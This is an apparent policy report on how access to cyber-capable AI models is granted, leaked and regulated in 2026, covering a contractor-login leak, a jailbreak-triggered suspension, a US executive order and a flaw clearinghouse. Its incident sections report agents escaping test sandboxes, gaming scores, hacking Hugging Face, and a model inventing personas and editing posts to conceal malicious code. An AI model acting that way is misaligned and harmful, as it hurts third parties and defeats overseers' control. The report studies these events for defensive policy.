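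OpenAI has moved some way towards selecting among applicants. Its current criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires a judgement about whose work matters most. Anthropic made the same kind of judgement when it favoured large suppliers. Anthropic has since opened its programme to individuals, and Google has begun offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without security restrictions. The companies seem to be converging on tiers, with the strictest checks for the most capable models, much as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed in 2025. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how OpenAI also expanded the supply of its models in August to security companies for use in their own products and services, which a hospital can benefit from without applying for access itself.

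The case for wide access would be stronger if small organisations and independent researchers produced many of the fixes, and if OpenAI could show that verified accounts were rarely abused. A narrow programme would look better if a few large members produced nearly all the useful fixes, because admitting thousands of others would then add risk for little gain. Attacks traced to verified users would also support a narrow programme. Attacks by people who bypassed the public model's refusals would be evidence against releasing such models widely, but wouldn't show that OpenAI had approved too many defenders.

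The published totals can't settle the matter. In April, OpenAI said Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of serious vulnerabilities, compared with 629 known patches from Glasswing's open-source work. But OpenAI's figure covers a scanning product rather than the work of verified members, and Glasswing's leaves out any fixes partners made in their own code. A fair comparison would need counts of fixes and confirmed abuse for each tier, with members grouped by size.

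## Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and other routes of leakage

Checking applicants protects a restricted model only if people who never applied can't reach it. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a few outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later.

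### The April incident

Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration of the model as evidence. The users belonged to a private Discord group that collects information about unreleased AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how they got in. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's login details. They then worked out where the model was hosted, with help from information leaked from Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. On this account, the group didn't have to break into Anthropic or any Glasswing partner.

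Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment, and that it had no sign the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. The details about the contractor's employee and the Mercor information come from Bloomberg's reporting, as does a further claim that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. A live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but weaker evidence of how it got in or what it did before the demonstration.

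The group reportedly used the model regularly but avoided security work so as not to attract attention. Its members described their motive as curiosity, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) reported that they still had access, again citing Bloomberg. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what its investigation found or when the access ended. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a long account of its security work since the spring, came out on 31 August and does not mention the incident.

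Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) argues that if hobbyists could get in, people should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had done so too, and that if the access didn't matter, Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China had already breached the model. Neither offered evidence. The hobbyists had the advantage of already knowing someone at the contractor, but an intelligence agency could recruit or hack such a person, and it wouldn't show a journalist that it had access. The incident makes it more plausible that a state gained access, but doesn't show that one did.

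It is also possible that the model is dangerous but this leak was minor. As far as anyone has reported, the group could send requests to the model but never had its parameters, so closing an account would end its access.

### Logins, insiders and dishonest customers

Access is probably most likely to leak through misused login details, because people share, reuse and accidentally publish them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found 14 working logins for Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in one public dataset. The harm depends on how long the misused account stays open. In the April case, the account stayed open for at least two weeks, long enough for a more active group to have built many exploits.

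An insider is someone whose own access is legitimate. The contractor's employee in April may have been one, but the reports don't make clear how willingly that person helped. An insider at a customer can pass on only what the customer's account allows. An employee of the developer who copied the model's parameters would do far more harm, but this is probably much rarer because few people can access them. Anthropic has been reducing the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the parameters.

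A verified user might also use the model for attacks. Any one user is unlikely to do this, but in a programme of thousands someone probably will, and the harm could be serious because vetted users have the most permissive models. There is little public evidence on this risk. An article reproduced by Rep. Liccardo's office reports that the Trump administration became concerned in 2026 about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos. That concern isn't evidence that the company misused the model.

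### Copies of the model and lists of flaws

Someone with ordinary access to a model can copy part of its ability without stealing its parameters. They send it many requests, save the answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. If a useful set of answers contained a billion tokens, it would cost $125,000 at Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview's output, which a company or a government could easily afford. Avoiding detection is harder, because the operator of a programme with 50 members can see which of them is suddenly requesting a billion tokens, though a patient attacker could spread the requests over several accounts.

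For a closely watched model, distillation seems less likely than a stolen login, and the copy would probably be weaker than the original. But the copy could do lasting harm because nobody could switch it off. Members of Congress were worried about copying before Mythos Preview came out. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) quotes a letter in which Representative Josh Gottheimer warned that the United States would lose its edge if someone replicated Claude. The letter followed a leak of Anthropic's source code and does not document a case of distillation.

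An attacker who steals a list of unpatched flaws doesn't need the model. Each maintainer holds only the reports about its own program, while the developer that found the flaws holds all of them, which makes it the best target. In November, thousands of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. Any large company could be breached. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. A company may keep its list of flaws elsewhere, but the story shows how a supplier's software can let intruders past the company's defences.

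Leaks of single flaws, like those from Microsoft's partners and the PHP embargo, are better documented than the theft of a whole list. A stolen list would be very harmful at first but, like a single leaked flaw, would become less so as users installed patches.

### OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face

A permissive model can also do damage when its user is honest and the user's account is secure. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks, and had switched off the filters that normally block this work. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself) a program to break into. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in this test, away from one another.

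Agents that were stuck began leaving notes for others in a shared service that supplied them with software. They then exploited flaws in that service to get online. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

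The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within four hours they had found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the program. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

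The test encouraged this behaviour. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The harm was limited. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines to respond. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next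 day. The account of the damage comes largely from OpenAI, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. Greenblatt and his colleagues did not examine the extent of the break-in or OpenAI's safeguards.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw them leaving notes and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led other staff to the message board, and they decided the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the shared service and crashed it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again a day later.

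OpenAI has since locked away the research model and tightened the isolation of its tests. When it tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and gives it tools, it requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. When OpenAI ran its current monitor on the July records, it flagged activity from more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

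OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. This is reassuring about ordinary customers, but less so about vetted customers who run permissive models inside their own software. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside investigators doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

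### The UK's July test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and when someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Another agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts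 it had left behind.

AISI found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The institute is now adding finer controls on internet access and monitors that can block an action as it happens. It also checks that each task is solvable, because faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe in its October assessment.

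OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic announced on 30 July. One Claude model got into an organisation's production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. An outside evaluator had told the models they had no internet access but had mistakenly left it on.

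These incidents make a model exceeding its task the best-documented route. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally. AISI's figures give a rough rate for a single hard test. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from the same run, so Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

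Glasswing partners probably see a much lower rate, since most of them scan their own code. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that they also get Mythos 5 without the filters of its public counterpart. A partner that gives the model an impossible task and an open internet connection recreates much of AISI's test. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing safety practices for these partners.

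### What each new member adds

Lindner thought the April leak was bound to happen and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. The arithmetic is the same as for companies keeping an embargo. If each of *n* members independently has a chance *p* of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The values of *p* below are invented, and the two values of *n* are roughly Glasswing's size before and after its June expansion.

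| Yearly chance per member | 50 members | 200 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 92.3% | More than 99.9% |

If *p* is 1%, expanding from 50 to 200 members changes a leak from somewhat unlikely to very likely. If *p* is 5%, a leak was already nearly certain, and the expansion mostly raises the expected number of leaks, from 2.5 a year to ten.

The actual leak came on the first day. With 50 members and a *p* of 1%, the chance of a leak on any particular day is about one in 730, so either Anthropic was very unlucky or the calculation leaves something out. The announcement may have raised the risk by telling people there was something to look for. The calculation also counts only members, but the login reportedly came from a contractor working for Anthropic. If so, the same leak could have happened with five members.

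The members' risks are probably not independent either. Members share contractors, cloud services and login software, so one break-in could expose many of them. Anthropic announced three incidents in July and later found a fourth like them, and it traced all four to tests built by the same partner. In the extreme case, the only risk to 200 members would be a shared login service with a 1% yearly chance of failure. The yearly chance of a leak would then be 1% instead of 86.6%, but a leak would expose all 200 at once. Some members are also less secure than others, and attackers will look for the weakest.

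The duration of a leak may matter more than the number of members. If *p* is 1% and each leak lasts 14 days, 50 members produce an average of seven days of unauthorised access a year. With 200 members and leaks that last one day, the average is two days. A developer that detects misuse quickly could therefore admit four times as many defenders and still reduce total exposure.

### Which precautions would have helped

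Logging is the usual way to detect misuse, but its success depends on what the developer looks for. The Discord group reportedly avoided security tasks, so monitoring only for attacks would have missed it. A check for unfamiliar devices or locations might have caught it. Someone also needs the authority to act on what the logs show. OpenAI's staff found the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test run.

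Logging also conflicts with some customers' zero data retention arrangements. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining the data. This partly resolves the conflict, though investigators will have less to examine after a leak.

A hardware key, which OpenAI requires of individual members, would have made the April login harder to share, but a willing insider can still log in and let friends use the session. Hardware keys also do little to protect the tokens that programs use to log in to each other, since no person is there to touch the key. The 14 Hugging Face logins were tokens of this kind. Developers can restrict these tokens to particular network addresses and replace them often.

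Limiting scope helps against more of these routes than the other precautions do. After the April incident, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* advised companies to give outside firms only the access they need. A contractor hired to evaluate one model should not be able to reach others. For agents, Anthropic now asks outside testers to use a sealed sandbox with no internet access by default, have the model try to escape it under supervision before the real test, and state the permitted targets in every prompt. It also recommends telling a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet, because a model told the latter may treat a real company as part of a simulation.

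These limits make some work harder. A tester hired by a bank to attack its website needs internet access, and AISI had left the connection on because real attackers have one. A list of permitted addresses, enforced outside the model, would allow such tests while blocking most other targets.

Quick revocation limits the damage from a stolen login or a dishonest customer, if the developer revokes every credential. OpenAI cancelled its agents' credentials in early July, but agents later stole a key that could create new ones. On 19 July, agents running a different model found that key among files left in the shared service and made themselves administrators again. Revocation can also cut off the wrong people, as it did in August when five researchers lost OpenAI access.

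## The June 2026 US executive order and the suspension of two Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the US government use their most capable models before other outsiders could. Ten days later, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order and the suspension rested on different legal powers, but each gave officials influence over which defenders get a model and when.

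### What Trump ordered

The White House almost issued the order in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that officials had already invited AI executives when they abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, the main change in the final version was to cut the maximum time the government could have a model before other partners from 90 days to 30.

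That change matters a great deal to other defenders. If attackers are four to seven months behind, as the AI Security Institute estimated for open-weight models in mid-2026, a 90-day wait would use up 43% to 75% of these defenders' head start, while a 30-day wait uses up 14% to 25%. The loss may be smaller, because some open-weight developers learn from models that others have released and would also have to wait.

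The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out an arrangement with four parts:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.
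2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The terms have to protect the developer's secrets and guard against misuse by insiders.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

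The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner and the first to get access. The order sets no limit on how long the remaining partners may have the model before the public does. It also states that this part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model.

Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also created a clearinghouse for software flaws.

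Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that only part of this is voluntary. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that developers can decline to hand over a model but can't see or contest the test used to label it. But the label alone creates no duty under the order, and the NSA would have trouble testing an unreleased model without its developer's help. The secrecy is a more serious problem for outsiders, who can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it evenly.

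### A framework that few people have read

Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the arrangement. A White House official announced on 3 August that the agencies had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026) and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

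The White House decided to share the framework's details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know. Most of what is public comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the meetings, who spoke to Nolan or to Axios for *Scoop* (2026).

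| | Order of 2 June | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
| Who assesses them | The NSA director decides which models qualify | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | Up to 30 days before release, with a model as close to finished as possible |
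| Protection of the model | Confidentiality and security terms | Secure storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' use |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | No public list |

Nolan interprets the limits on employees' use as applying to the developer's own staff. That would reduce the risk from a powerful model already in internal use, but it could delay fixes. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws in the weeks before it announced the model. Under a strict review, its staff might have had to wait a month to start that work.

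The framework leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that most worry US officials. Excluding the Chinese models makes little practical difference, because their developers would be unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, and US officials can download the models once they are public. The exclusion affects American developers of open-weight models more. They avoid the review, but some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

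Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but no public record shows that anyone has submitted a model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) covers an August talk by the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, who described extensive conversations with developers but did not name the companies or disclose whether any had provided an unreleased model.

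The government also has separate testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in 2024, and with Google, Microsoft and xAI, signed in May (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Outsiders may now learn less from government tests. In June, a senator asked about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

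In October, Trump added a task force. He had ordered the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence", so he named it the Super Intelligence Force. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
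- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office

The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's responsibilities (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

The task force is meant to build on an accord that six AI companies signed in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump also wants the task force to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure, but Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, notes that it does not include CISA, the agency responsible for helping infrastructure operators with security.

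### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5, the safeguarded public version of Mythos 5, had been available for only a few days when the government acted.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department used export controls, which govern sending sensitive technology abroad and can also apply when a company shares technology with a foreign national inside the country.

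Anthropic disabled the models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the government had not told it to turn them off for Americans. Anthropic probably could not sort users by nationality at short notice. One company account might serve employees from twenty countries, and even the identity checks that developers run on security researchers may not establish citizenship, since a driving licence doesn't show it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they now need controls for sorting users by nationality.

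The letter cited national security without giving details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government acted because officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the model had identified a few minor flaws, all already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

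Anthropic complied but objected. The US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms. In thousands of hours of testing, none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought that no developer could currently prevent every narrower jailbreak. It relied instead on making jailbreaks limited or expensive and on monitoring users closely enough to stop the attacks that got through. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set by law.

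Only Anthropic's account of the evidence is public, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse. Any maintainer might make the same request. The method might have been dangerous if it had also worked for serious flaws, but the demonstration Anthropic saw did not show that it did.

The ban was also a poor response to a jailbreak. American criminals could use the same jailbreak as foreign ones, and vetted users of Mythos 5 already had a model with fewer safeguards to bypass. Officials may have chosen export controls because they were the quickest legal power available. They may also have had other worries about Mythos, such as their reported concern about a South Korean telecommunications company with access to it.

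Selected organisations got access back on 26 June, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

### What defenders lost

There is very little public evidence of harm to defenders. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, so the government's action cut off some of its own staff. No hospital, utility or Glasswing partner seems to have published an account of work it had to stop.

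The loss may well have been small. Few organisations could have depended on Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic's other models kept running, and the directive did not name Mythos Preview, so partners who still had that model could presumably continue to use it. Open-source maintainers had more reports of flaws than they could handle, so an 18-day pause in finding new ones would have delayed few patches and might have given some maintainers time to catch up.

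The suspension could have disrupted other defenders' work much more severely. A hospital security team using Fable 5 to trace an intruder that Friday evening would have had to switch to another model or continue by hand. An organisation that uses a model to check every software update before release would have had to delay its updates or release them unchecked. These cases are hypothetical, but any defender who routinely relies on a hosted model runs the same risk.

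A second supplier offers some protection, and in June Trump told national security agencies to avoid depending on a single company. But a second American supplier is subject to the same government. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public, OpenAI restricted its newest model at the government's request.

No government can switch off an open-weight model that a defender has already downloaded. Such a model would be months behind the best closed ones, but it may be good enough in an emergency. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines when it responded to the July intrusion. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that US restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign customers, and the events of 12 June would give defenders in other countries a good reason to switch to Chinese models.

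### Whether a developer can refuse

The order does not give the government the power to demand models from developers. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that no president could go further without Congress, because existing security laws offer no obvious basis for compelling developers to submit models. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues find no penalty for developers that don't participate, but warn that they might lose government contracts or not be chosen as trusted partners.

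OpenAI's experience suggests that companies feel more pressure than this. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Stratfor describes the partners as vetted by the government, while OpenAI said only that it had told officials who was taking part. By 8 July, Axios was reporting that the administration had approved a broad launch. All this happened weeks before the voluntary framework was finished, and two weeks after two Anthropic models were suspended overnight.

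The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the government now licenses models in all but name. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often opposes Trump, but critics on the other side agree on this point. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute as saying that officials were building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

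The Center goes further and accuses the administration of punishing companies that don't comply, but the evidence for that is weaker. Anthropic had cooperated with the government's tests of Fable 5, and nobody has shown that it refused a request before the suspension. However, the company was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it declined to relax limits on military use of its models. Retaliation is possible, but a sincere overreaction to a jailbreak would also explain the suspension.

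The motive for the suspension hardly matters to a developer deciding how to answer the next request. If it was a punishment, refusing is dangerous, and if it was a mistake, the developer has good reason to keep officials well informed so that they don't make another. The arrangement is legally voluntary, but a large American developer would probably need a strong reason to decline. This judgement is based on two companies' experiences in one month, and would be weaker if a developer refused and faced no consequences.

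### An agency that protects networks and breaks into them

Getting access to a new model first helps the government defend its systems. Agencies can use the model to attack their own networks, fix the weaknesses it finds and warn infrastructure operators before anyone else can use the model. They can also test a developer's safeguards using classified knowledge of how hostile states operate.

The same month is also useful for spying. In August, Kosiba said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

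These jobs conflict because governments, companies and hospitals in different countries run much of the same software. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in an operating system used by both a Chinese ministry and a hospital in Ohio. If it tells the software maker, both get a patch and the NSA loses a way into the ministry's systems. If it keeps quiet, the hospital remains exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

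This danger has a precedent from 2017, when an unidentified group published EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that experts widely attribute to the NSA. Microsoft had released a patch a month before, but many organisations had not installed it. Criminals and states used the exploit in attacks that disrupted hospitals in Britain and companies around the world.

The US government has an internal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but outsiders rarely learn of individual decisions. The June order does not require agencies to report the flaws they find while testing a covered model. Developers could make reporting a condition of access, since the order lets them agree on restrictions on how the government uses their models. It is unknown whether any developer has done so.

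The conflict also affects who gets a model next. Suppose the NSA finds 40 useful flaws during its 30 days. Trusted partners who then get the same model will find many of the same flaws, and if they patch 30 of the 40, the NSA has ten left. An agency that wanted to keep flaws available for its own use would therefore prefer fewer partners and a later release. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the government helps to choose the partners. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has delayed anyone's access for this reason, but such evidence would be hard to find because the framework and the list of partners are both secret.

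Better models also make secrecy less useful. If open-weight models can find the same flaws within months, a flaw that the NSA keeps secret will soon be available to its rivals, who can use it against American hospitals and companies. The agency would then have more reason to disclose the flaws it finds and to do so sooner.

Secret selection could also lead to favouritism. The Center for American Progress speculates that officials could give early access to one political party and not the other. Companies compete for early access too, and those left out would have no published criteria to appeal to.

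Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models. That agency would decide which models are covered, instead of the NSA, which can benefit from unpatched flaws. It would probably still need the NSA's help with testing, because few others know as much about how states attack networks. It could limit the NSA's conflict of interest by requiring testers to report every flaw they find to the software's maker.

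## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that Trump created in the June order. It is meant to collect reports of flaws found by AI models, sort them and get the important ones fixed. Maintainers were already receiving more reports than they could handle, and many operators had little idea which of the resulting patches mattered most.

The order, which Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* quotes, gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House announced it on 14 July, 12 days after that deadline. Gold Eagle has four tasks:

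- keep participants from wasting effort by scanning the same code
- find flaws and confirm that they are real
- rank the fixes by urgency
- coordinate the patches and get them to users

### Who takes part

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with help from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* also lists the national cyber director and the NSA director among the officials in charge.

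The government has not named the companies. Anthropic has said it would take part. It also promised officials early access to its reports on attackers, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). WaterISAC, through which US water utilities exchange warnings, is also involved, as its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* confirms.

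Accounts of the other members conflict. A Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), includes developers of open-source AI models, which in the United States would mean companies such as Meta and Nvidia. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) instead lists "open-source software partners", the people who maintain free programs. The White House version is more likely, because officials spent much of the launch briefing praising those maintainers.

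Officials also told reporters that they would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for software flaws. Two weeks earlier, the government was still restricting access to Mythos 5.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a security firm's model finds the flaw in the file-transfer program from the earlier example. In July, the firm would have reported it to Gold Eagle through VINCE, a website where finders, software makers and coordinators discuss flaws in private. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had run the site since 2020. The finder fills in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* with the product and version, a technical description of up to 20,000 characters, the conditions an attacker would need and, if possible, a proof of concept. The finder can use a pseudonym.

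Officials have described what should happen next only in outline.

| Step | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing code to scan | Participants should avoid duplicating work | How they tell one another what they are scanning |
| Reporting | The form on VINCE | Whether members can send findings in bulk |
| Confirming | Software checks reports and removes duplicates | How often it is wrong, and when a person checks |
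| Ranking | Government and industry engineers set priorities | Their criteria |
| Fixing | The same engineers help with repairs | Who they are, how many, and which programs they help |
| Distributing | In July, officials were building a system meant to prevent leaks | Whether it works, and who gets early warnings |
| Installing | Each operator decides | Whether anyone keeps track |

Even the order of the first steps is unclear. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive describes VINCE as the place where anyone can report flaws to Gold Eagle, but CISA, quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, describes Gold Eagle as an additional source of reports. CISA's guidance, quoted by the law firm Wiley Rein in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), is to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". That wording leaves it unclear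 whether a researcher should use VINCE for a flaw she found with a model and then confirmed herself.

On 17 September, CISA launched VINCE-NT, which it runs itself, to replace the website (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use the new system, although CERT/CC still accepts reports through the old one. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) lists better sorting of urgent reports and automated help with advisories among the improvements. CISA does not appear to have explained how Gold Eagle connects to VINCE-NT.

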